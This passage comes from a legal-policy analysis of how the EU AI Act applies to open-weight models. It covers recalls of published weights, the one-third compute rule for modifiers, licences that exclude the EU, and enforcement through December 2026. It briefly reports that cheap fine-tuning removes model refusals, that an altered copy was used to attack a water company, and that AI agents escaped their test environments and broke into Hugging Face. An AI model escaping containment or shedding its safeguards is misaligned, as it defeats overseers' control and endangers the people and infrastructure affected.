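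Removing a model from one hub can also increase the number of copies elsewhere. Civitai, a hub for image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before removal. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to archive these models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A provider that plans a removal should therefore delete the files first and explain afterwards. This is also a reason to keep a structured dialogue with the AI Office confidential until the files are gone.

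The Code gives changing a model's licence as an example of restricting supply, but this mostly affects new recipients. Some common permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, grant copyright permissions that the licensor can't revoke, so people who already hold the model under one of these licences can keep using and sharing it.

A provider has more options before release. Open-weight models with systemic risk do not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption, so the provider would not forfeit it by using a more restrictive licence. The licence could require users to stop using the model or update it when the provider announces a serious danger. That would give honest companies a legal reason to comply with a recall, but attackers would ignore it.

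If a company replaces a model's files on a hub with corrected ones under the same name, programs that fetch the latest files whenever they start will update automatically. Programs that use a saved copy or ask for a specific version will keep the old one. Hubs may also keep earlier versions in a page's history, and the company would have to delete those too.

A correction helps more against harm from ordinary use than against harm from deliberate misuse. Suppose the model has a fault that makes it write insecure code, and users who account for 80% of its use switch to a corrected version after one month. Over three years, the fault does as much harm as 8 months of full use (1 + 35 × 0.2), instead of 36. But if the model helps people attack water companies, the attackers have no reason to update, so the correction prevents almost none of the harm from existing copies.

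Another limit is that a developer can make a new model safer without changing the old one, as Microsoft did in December 2025. It published a smaller speech model with voices in an embedded format, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and people who wanted other voices had to contact the company.

The company can write to its paying customers, but it doesn't know most of the other companies that build on the model. To reach them, it can publish a warning on the hub page and send it to security mailing lists and the press. Part of this is already a legal duty, because Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to keep their information for downstream companies up to date, including information on the model's limits. If the software firm in Lyon learns that the assistant can be turned against its customers' networks, it can limit what the assistant may access or switch to another model.

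**Supplying filters and detection tools.** An attacker can leave out a filter, but his potential targets can use detection tools without his cooperation. The company could study the weights and commands that investigators recovered, work out how the altered copy navigated the control network, and give other water companies a program that recognises the pattern. Those companies could also close the gaps the copy exploited. Of the seven steps, this is the most likely to reduce harm from copies held by attackers.

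The company can close its hosted service completely, and this comes closest to a real recall because it disables the hosted model for every customer at once. But closing it may be a poor choice if customers then download a copy, because the company would lose its logs and the power to ban accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its hosted models in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Unless the service itself is dangerous, keeping it open with stricter filters could be safer than closing it.

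### The argument from impossibility

No combination of these steps reaches every copy, so a publisher of open weights could argue as follows.

1. Recalling a model means getting every copy back or making it unusable.
2. A provider that has published the weights cannot do this.
3. The law does not require the impossible, a principle that goes back to Roman law.
4. The provider therefore has no duty to recall the model, and the Commission cannot validly request it.

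The first premise is doubtful because Article 3 defines a recall by its aim. A carmaker that writes to every owner has recalled a car even if some owners throw the letter away. Similarly, a provider that deletes its files, asks hubs to delete theirs and tells users to stop using the model has arguably recalled it, although copies survive. On this reading, the duty requires effort rather than success, so the provider can fulfil it.

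A recall can have a modest aim that a provider can achieve, such as getting the software firm in Lyon and similar companies to stop using the model. A critic could object that nobody can aim at a result they know to be out of reach, but that objection doesn't apply to a recall of this kind.

Some other provisions require more than effort. Measure 4.2 requires signatories to "ensure" that risks "are and will remain acceptable" before they proceed, whereas one part of the Code's monitoring measure requires only "best efforts". Under the implementing regulation, the European Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the measures it requested are "ineffective", however hard the provider tried. The regulation cites Article 93(3) for those measures, but this is probably a drafting mistake, since the Commission requests them under Article 93(1).

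These texts can be reconciled if the signatory only has to try to recall the model, but must actually bring risk to an acceptable level before it continues. If it can't, it has to stop supplying and developing the model, which it has the power to do. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by others, but it is hard to see how a signatory "proceeds" with something a stranger does on a private machine.

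The second premise overstates the company's inability to act. The company controls its own page and service, and it can persuade some of the people who hold copies. Even if it can't reach the rest, that doesn't excuse it from doing what it can.

The Court of Justice takes a similar approach when the Commission orders a government to recover illegal subsidies. The government can plead that recovery is absolutely impossible, but not if it has only reported difficulties without seriously trying to recover the money. The comparison is loose, because a software company is not a member state, but it suggests that a provider would have to try to comply, and document what failed, before pleading impossibility.

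The third premise is generally sound, but it may not help someone who caused the impossibility. EU courts usually reserve the force majeure defence for abnormal and unforeseeable events outside a person's control. Losing control of published weights is foreseeable and results from the provider's own decision to publish them.

Article 53(2) denies the open-source exemption to models with systemic risk, which would be pointless if nobody could lawfully publish such a model openly. If the release was lawful, being unable to retrieve the copies can't be a breach in itself. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted "intentionally or negligently". A company that tested its model carefully and published it with an adequate margin below its risk limit was probably not negligent just because it can't retrieve the copies. If its own tests had already put the model above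 that limit, the negligence would lie in the decision to publish. A case about a failed recall would therefore depend largely on what the provider knew when it released the model.

### Whether proportionality settles the matter

The Commission may never need to decide whether a measure is impossible, because the texts limit what it can ask for. Article 93 requires a measure to be "necessary and appropriate". The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Guidelines call for measures that are effective, adequate and proportionate. An order to retrieve every copy of the example model would fail these tests because it would achieve nothing more than the feasible steps do.

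The European Commission excuses providers of older models from retraining them if retraining is impossible, provided they disclose and justify the reason. It offers no similar relief for recalls, but a provider that can't retrieve copies would probably also do well to say exactly what it can't do and why.

Proportionality doesn't excuse a provider from every difficult measure. Deleting a model's page and issuing a warning may be proportionate but not "effective" or "adequate" if a serious risk remains. If a model is dangerous enough, there may be no measure after release that meets all three conditions.

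### Inability to recall as a reason not to publish

Critics of open release can use the same fact as the argument from impossibility to reach the opposite conclusion. They can argue that a provider that can't recall a model can't correct a mistake about its risks, so it should not publish the model. The Code partly supports this view, since signatories must ensure that risks will *remain* acceptable.

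Taken literally, this would rule out every open-weight model with systemic risk, because no provider can recall every copy of one. That goes further than the Act, which is written on the assumption that such models can be lawful. It also leaves out the benefits of release. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, but their point has independent support. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's investigation, and it used open-weight models instead.

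A recall would affect defenders first, because they are the most likely to comply, while attackers would keep their copies. This is a reason for the Commission to be careful about requesting a recall when the danger comes from misuse, and to consider detection tools and repairs to vulnerable systems instead.

A narrower version of the critics' argument is convincing. A provider should publish weights only if the risk from misuse would be acceptable even if it never recovered a single copy. Its Framework shouldn't list recall as a safeguard against attackers, but it can count updates as partial protection against faults in ordinary use if the provider has evidence of how quickly users install them. The company in the example can meet this standard by using the larger safety margin for irreversible releases, and could still publish a model that passes.

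### What no decision has settled

The Commission's powers over models began only in August 2026, and as of early October neither it nor the Court of Justice appears to have decided what a recall of published weights requires. Several questions remain open:

- whether the recall of a model extends to people who are not deployers, such as the student at home;
- whether the Commission must evaluate a model before it can request a recall;
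- whether a provider has withdrawn a model if it has stopped its own supply but other businesses still offer copies;
- how hard a provider must press hubs and users before it has done enough;
- whether publishing the weights can count as negligence when a later recall fails.

Until there is an answer, the company has good reason to offer the AI Office specific commitments in a structured dialogue. It could promise to delete its files within a day, keep a warning online for five years, and supply water companies with a detection tool. If the Commission made these commitments binding, the company would have a list of tasks it could complete instead of an uncertain duty to recall the model. The Commission could still reopen any proceedings it had closed if the company broke its promises or the model's systemic risks changed significantly.

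## Who is responsible for altered, rehosted and EU-excluded copies

Any commitments the company makes to the AI Office bind only the company. By September 2027, other people may have retrained the example model, put it on their own servers or built it into products. Some of them may have duties of their own, but the Act leaves this unclear. Recital 97 says models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", but no article specifies when someone who modifies a model becomes the new model's provider. Sun and colleagues note that gaps in the Act's definitions make it uncertain who has a provider's duties in complex deployments.

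### The one-third rule

The European Commission treats a downstream modifier (someone who changes another provider's model) as a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is compute, so a modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The example model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The compute figures below come from the formula 6 × P × D, and the cost figures are based on the about $34 million spent on computing to train the original model.

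| Further training of the example model | Compute | Share of the original | Approximate cost | Over the line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion tokens | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | 0.002% | 680 dollars | No |
| 100 billion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.2% | 68,000 dollars | No |
| 5 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | 3.4 million dollars | No |
| 20 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 13.6 million dollars | Yes |

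The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Modifiers of large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less new data.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, and that model has systemic risk, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the example model, a modifier would reach that threshold after training on 5.6 trillion new tokens instead of 17 trillion. Some modifiers can therefore become providers only because the developer kept its training compute secret, so they have a good reason to ask for the figure.

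The consultation draft of the Guidelines set a much lower compute threshold for the basic duties. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the threshold was around 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a modifier of the example model would reach after training on 5 billion tokens. For the systemic-risk duties, the draft used a third of 10^25 FLOP, and Pinsent Masons report that the AI Office knew of no existing modification that large. The Commission still expects few modifiers to reach the threshold today, and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

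### What a modifier owes

Suppose a company in Warsaw trains the example model on another 20 trillion tokens and publishes the result in 2028. The Commission presumes that the new version also has high-impact capabilities, so the company becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the data it added.

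Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises a modifier's obligations as limited to the modification. That limit works for documentation, but the modifier has to assess the risk of the whole model. If the original model scores 48 on a biology test and the modified version scores 61, the Warsaw company can't assess the 13-point increase separately. It has to decide whether a model that scores 61 is safe enough to release.

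The company that made the example model remains the provider of its own version. It is probably not responsible for the Warsaw version, because the Commission gives duties to the modifier on the grounds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large change affects systemic risk.

The same reasoning applies to the altered copy used in the attack on the water company. Fine-tuning it would have taken far less than 10^25 FLOP, so no new provider took over. The better reading is that the copy was still a version of the original provider's model, and that the original provider had to report the incident.

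### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the rule's threshold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten hostile training examples, costing less than 0.20 dollars, compromised the safeguards of a hosted OpenAI model. He calls this a "regulatory blind spot" because the most dangerous modifications use too little compute to trigger the rule. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

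On one of two readings of the Guidelines, the original provider has to plan for these changes. The Commission moves the duties to the modifier when a change is too large to foresee, which implies that the original provider should foresee smaller ones. The Code supports this reading because its signatories must test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks.

A provider can know that people will remove a model's refusals without being able to calculate everything fine-tuning might do, and it can make and test a version without refusals itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It is much harder to foresee what a stranger could add with a private collection of specialist data. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating in advance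 how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would arrive soon.

On the other reading, the modifier becomes a provider anyway, because compute is only an indicator. The underlying test lists systemic risk separately from capabilities, so a change could be significant even if the model gains no new capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also reads the test as one that the Commission applies case by case.

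The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Guidelines also require a modifier to notify the Commission only if it exceeds that threshold. So the Commission will probably not treat somebody who removes refusals using little compute as a provider, though the Court of Justice could.

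Even a broader test would miss many people who alter or share copies. An attacker who alters a copy only for his own use has not placed a model on the market. A volunteer who uploads an uncensored version for free may not be acting in the course of a commercial activity. If the original provider did not have to plan for changes that take few resources, nobody would have to assess them, which is a strong practical reason to prefer the reading that requires the provider to do so.

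### Training divided between companies

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. The developer of the earlier model with 49 billion active parameters would cross that threshold by training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If an unrelated company did the same training instead, it would use only 17% of the original compute and would not become a provider under the indicator, and the original developer's model would still be below the threshold.

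Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that, under the draft Guidelines, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute and the original compute together passed 10^25 for the first time. They supported this rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by dividing the training among themselves. The final Guidelines leave it out. The Commission counts a second company's training as the developer's own if that company works on the developer's behalf, but not if the two companies are unconnected.

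### Whether compute is the right measure

Hacker and Holweg, writing about the draft, accept a high compute threshold only alongside a second test. Under that test, a modifier would also count as a provider if a short structured review of the likely consequences found a major new risk. Their example is a model that looks up documents before it answers. Connecting it to an ordinary company archive would normally raise no major risk, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency could. Neither change involves training, so a compute threshold can't distinguish them.

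They also describe an organisation that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original providers had duties, the organisation would have none under Article 55, and in their view the original provider would not be responsible either, because it did not do the fine-tuning. Under their test, the organisation would become a provider. The drawback is that every modifier would have to do a review, and one with bad intentions would be unlikely to report the result.

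Pacchiardi and colleagues would prefer to measure changes in behaviour directly, or at least to test how well compute predicts them. The relationship depends on the method, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve more with less compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They don't list compute as a usable measure for quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely.

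For their preferred measure, evaluators score the original and the altered model on several broad abilities and add up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + … + |Cₙ − Cₙ′|

Here C₁ is the original model's score on the first ability and C₁′ is the altered model's. If the scores change from (4, 3, 5, 4) to (4, 4, 5, 6), the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Regulators could count the altered model as new if the distance exceeds some limit, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers.

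This would be a better test of whether a model has become more capable, but it could still miss the removal of refusals. A version that answers every dangerous question may have the same broad abilities as the original, so d would be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, which would address this, but they leave the details to future work.

The case for the Commission's rule is mainly practical. The Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden, and a compute threshold lets them check quickly whether the rule covers them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), which appeared before the Guidelines, argues more broadly for caution, because modifiers are so numerous, diverse and spread around the world that regulating all of them directly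 could be impractical and could hold back innovation. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will have to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That division of work is sensible for the example model. The firm in Lyon might fine-tune its copy on a billion tokens of customer emails, and a full systemic-risk assessment of its changes would cost far more than the 680 dollars of computing. Thousands of such assessments would also overwhelm the AI Office. But the one-third rule is defensible only if the original provider's assessment covers cheap modifications. If a provider tests only the version it uploads, the rule leaves a serious gap in the assessment of those modifications.

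### Hubs, cloud companies and integrators

Most businesses that pass a model on don't alter it enough to become its provider, but they may know much more about how it is used than the company that trained it.

| Business | Likely position under the Act | What it could tell the original provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hub that hosts the company's upload | Not the provider of the model | Downloads, altered versions that name their parent, complaints, and account details if the page requires a login |
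| A cloud company that runs the unaltered model for customers | Not the provider of the model, which is already on the market; possibly the provider of an AI system | Amount of use, patterns of misuse, closed accounts and perhaps logs |
| The firm in Lyon, which builds the model into a product | Provider of the AI system | Which version it uses and for what, how it fails, and what users complain about |

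Chapter V does not require any of them to pass this information to the original provider. The cloud company's records would be the most valuable, because it can record the same use of the model that the provider could if it hosted the model itself. In the LAMEHUG case, for example, the host held any logs of the malware's requests. Privacy law and customer contracts may prevent a cloud company from sharing what individual customers wrote, but it could usually share totals, such as the number of accounts it closed for attempted hacking.

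The company can try to get this information by contract. It could offer large hosts early access to new versions in return for a monthly report on misuse. It could also make incident reporting a condition of its licence for businesses that serve the model to others. Neither step would cover people who run the model privately.

CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that integrators have duties for their own systems, separate from those of the model's provider. These duties can change with the system's use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the case of a system designed for ordinary use that someone repurposes for a high-risk area. If the insurer in the example starts using the Lyon assistant to assess applicants for health insurance, it can become the provider of a high-risk system. The company that trained the model keeps its duties for the model.

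Hacker and Holweg argue that a business can also become a model's provider by putting its own name on it. They would apply Article 25's rule for high-risk systems to models by analogy. On their reading, a firm that gives its staff an open-source model under the name "PromptCompany-GPT" would be a provider even if it changed nothing. This goes further than the Act's definition, under which a provider must develop the model or have it developed. A cloud company can avoid being treated as a provider on this basis by keeping the model's original name.

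Article 89(2) also allows a downstream provider to send the AI Office a reasoned complaint that a model's provider has broken the rules. The firm in Lyon could file one if the company had hidden a known flaw, although the firm might first have to show that it counts as a downstream provider despite having no contract.

### Licences that exclude the EU

Under the Guidelines, a developer that supplies its model outside the EU can still be responsible for it under the Act. If another business builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market, with the original developer as its provider. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including in systems meant for the EU market, the business that built the system becomes the provider instead.

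Suppose the company in the example had excluded the EU in this way and sold no hosted access there. If the firm in Lyon built its assistant on the model anyway, it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. It would have to notify the Commission, test the model for systemic risks and document a training run it knows nothing about. The Guidelines limit a modifier's documentation to its own changes, but they set no such limit for an integrator of an excluded model. The Warsaw company, which spent 13.6 million dollars on further training, would therefore have less to document than a firm that changed nothing. A small firm could realistically comply only by choosing another model.

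The Court of Justice might not accept this result. The firm in Lyon did not develop the model or have it developed, so it does not fit the Act's definition of a provider. The Commission's reason is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, which is a sensible aim but doesn't change the definition.

Meta's Llama licences show how hard it can be to tell whether an exclusion is complete. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. The restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" that contains such a model, so an American company can build Llama 4 into a product and offer it to Europeans. According to Meta's question-and-answer page, an employee who lives in the EU may also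 use these models when working for a company based elsewhere.

The Commission asks whether a developer has excluded the EU market, not just the people and companies based there. Meta has arguably not done so, because its terms allow both use in the EU and products for European customers. On that reading, Meta would remain the provider when an American company sold such a product in the EU. Meta could reply that its clause is clear about who receives a licence, but restricting who receives a licence does not necessarily exclude the market.

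Meta's EU exclusion clause for multimodal models also doesn't cover every model whose policy contains it. Llama 3.3's policy includes the clause, but when ptrdvn asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether it applied to the 70-billion-parameter version, Meta's account replied that this model is text-only. The duties the clause might shift to others are probably the basic ones, because the published Llama 4 models have 17 billion active parameters and would need about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* presumes that the AI Act was the reason for the exclusion.

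Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used a broader exclusion in its licence for Hunyuan-A13B, a language model from June 2025. The licence grants no rights in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea and forbids using the model there. This comes much closer to what the Commission requires. Such terms don't automatically carry over to a developer's later models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, so an integrator has to read the licence for the exact version it plans to use.

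A licence that excludes the EU can't count as free and open-source under the Act, because it doesn't let everyone use the model. An integrator that becomes the provider of such a model therefore can't rely on the open-source exemption, even if the model has no systemic risk. It would have to produce the technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, which it has probably never seen.

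Some developers add a technical barrier. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the Hugging Face pages for its multimodal models blocked downloads from the EU. A barrier makes it easier to show that the developer did not supply the model to the EU market, but it can't stop someone outside the EU from downloading the files and uploading them again without the block.

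Anyone who uploads an excluded model in this way did not develop it, and the Commission's rule covers only businesses that build the model into a system. A student in the EU could download that copy and run it at home, and the model would still have no provider under the Act. If attackers in the EU used the same copy against another water company, Article 55 might not require anyone to report the incident.

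The company in the example could not put itself in this position just by changing its licence, because it sells hosted access to the same model in the EU. That service places the model on the EU market even if the licence for the weights excludes the EU.

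## Enforcement so far and what open-weight developers have done

Because the company in the example sells hosted access in the EU, it could lose customers and income there in a dispute with the Commission. A developer that only publishes weights from abroad has much less to lose. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. By early December it had used only the mildest of them, the request for information.

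### From a request for information to a fine

The procedure usually begins informally. The AI Office and the provider discuss the provider's risk assessment in technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission describes as a "first tool of choice". If these talks are not enough, the Commission may use its formal powers.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

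Accounts differ on what happens if a company doesn't reply to a request for information. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a company for the refusal alone. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes an extra step, in which the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that ignores that one. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. That wording fits Euractiv's account, but Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with any request under Article 91, so ignoring a simple request would be risky.

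Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. For a hosted model, the provider must grant it access. The Commission can download an open-weight model, but it still depends on the provider for training records, unpublished versions and the logs of any paid service.

The Commission can then request the measures in Article 93, up to a recall, or impose a fine under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3% for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros. If the company in the example had a turnover of 100 million euros, its maximum fine would be 15% of turnover. The actual amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, so small developers won't necessarily pay a larger share of their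 turnover than large ones.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories of the Code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. So far, signing has not protected companies from formal questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and each has received at least two requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Signing also gives the AI Office a detailed list of commitments to ask about, whereas with a company that hasn't signed, the office first has to find out what measures it uses instead.

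### The record from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August.

One set of questions concerned safety and security, and the other copyright and training data. In October, Virkkunen said that the safety questions had gone to about 10 companies with the most advanced models and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*. She confirmed that the recipients included Chinese companies. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 recipients for the copyright questions alone, but that is probably the total for both sets, as reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

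The safety questions covered

- protection of the models against theft by people or by AI;
- the access that companies give to external evaluators;
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out external evaluations.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says that external testing and monitoring after release are obligations under the Act. Article 55 doesn't expressly mention either. Recital 114 mentions both, but calls for external testing only "as appropriate", and the detailed commitments are in the voluntary Code. If the AI Office shares her reading, a company that declines to sign the Code would still have to address monitoring. A publisher of open weights would then need a credible account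 of how it monitors downloaded copies, even if it only searches public sources and tests popular altered versions.

On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

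According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. It received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. There had been no fine by then.

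These cases concern models running on their developers' own systems or those of testing partners, so they will not settle what a developer must do about downloaded copies. They give some idea of how the AI Office will approach that question. If companies with full logs can't say how many incidents they have had, the AI Office can't reasonably expect a complete count from a company without logs, though it can still ask what that company did to find out.

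The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), guidance dated 28 October, interprets the Code's commitment on who manages systemic risk within a company. Signatories must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. For an open-weight model, somebody should keep these responsibilities after the original team has moved on to a newer model. The guidance includes a checklist. It doesn't bind companies that haven't signed the Code.

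### The AI Office's staff and sources of information

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly different figure for the evaluation unit. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

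The safety group has about 10 companies, so 38 people amount to fewer than four per company, and each company may have several models. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but it still can't follow thousands of altered versions of open-weight models and will have to rely on others to report problems.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three new reporting tools. Companies that build on a model can report its provider through a dedicated channel, and people who work with a provider can use a whistleblower tool. The complaint tool for everyone else covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, not models themselves. The software firm in Lyon and an employee of the example company would therefore each have a channel. The water company that attackers harmed with an altered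 copy of the model would have none, though it could still write to the AI Office.

### What the large open-weight developers have signed and published

In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, plus xAI for the safety and security chapter alone. Mistral and OpenAI were on the list, but Meta and the main Chinese developers were not. Meta had refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, according to Euronews (2025).

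In the table, "unconfirmed" means the developer may have published such a document or may have sent one to the AI Office without publishing it.

| Developer | Signed the Code | Public Framework or Model Report | Monitoring, incident channels and action after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | Yes | Unconfirmed | The Code commits it to all three for models with systemic risk; its own procedures are unconfirmed |
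| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | Yes | A company-wide framework and a model card; a Model Report under the Code is unconfirmed | The model card warns that OpenAI can't add safeguards to copies or revoke access; monitoring of copies is unconfirmed |
| Meta, for Llama | No | A framework from 2025; no Model Report due under the Code | Addresses for reporting misuse and dangerous outputs; the licence lets Meta end the rights of users who break it |
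| Z.AI, for GLM | No | A framework written with Concordia AI; no Model Report due under the Code | The framework recommends new tests after material changes and study of abuse on comparable hosted systems |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Xiaomi | No | Frameworks unconfirmed; no Model Reports due under the Code | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are the most useful of these for judging a release, because they describe the company's own attempt to make the model dangerous. But OpenAI probably has no duties under Article 55 for this model, because it seems to be below the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The larger version uses about 5 billion active parameters, so by the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, it would need more than 300 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about nine times the largest training set in the Commission's worked examples. Developers of larger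 open-weight models have rarely reported comparable tests.

Llama 3 405B is well above the systemic-risk threshold, but Meta has until August 2027 to comply because the model is older. Meta committed in its February 2025 framework not to release a model it considers high-risk until it has reduced the risk. Its acceptable use policy for Llama gives an email address for reporting violations and a form for reporting dangerous outputs. The law doesn't yet require Meta to have these incident channels for Llama 3 405B, and they don't show how many reports Meta receives or what it does with them.

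Mistral made the most relevant promises by signing the Code, but its signature doesn't show whether it considers any of its open-weight models to have systemic risk. If it doesn't, the Code's safety chapter requires no Model Report. If it does, the report goes to the AI Office, and the Code calls for a public summary only if one is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Mistral could therefore have kept its promises without publishing anything.

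Z.AI's framework contains sensible advice on open-weight models, but publishing it doesn't prove that the company ran the recommended tests on its latest GLM model. Mistral's signing of the Code doesn't prove that Mistral ran such tests either.

The most demanding duties largely depend on providers' own declarations. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, urge the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about compute and evaluation results. Open weights make part of this easier because the AI Office can rerun a developer's tests on the published model. However, it can't work out the training compute from the weights or see whether anyone reads messages sent to a reporting address.

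### Acting against a provider outside the EU

The Next Web notes that the Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. The provider's EU representative gives the Commission a contact and a copy of the documentation. But Article 54 doesn't make the representative pay the provider's fines, and a provider that ignores the Act might not appoint one.

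Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states enforce the Commission's fines through their own civil procedures. That works if the provider has a bank account, property or paying customers in the EU. Courts outside the EU generally don't enforce foreign regulatory fines, so the Commission would struggle to collect from a company whose assets are all in China or the United States.

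In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the companies behind DeepSeek how they handled personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order did not stop people in Italy from downloading DeepSeek's open weights and running them without sending the companies any data.

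Blocking market access would probably have a similarly limited effect on weights hosted abroad. The Commission can ask the provider to stop offering the model in the EU, and the provider can block downloads from EU IP addresses on its own hub page. But Chapter V gives the Commission no express power to order a foreign hub to delete the files or a network operator to block the page.

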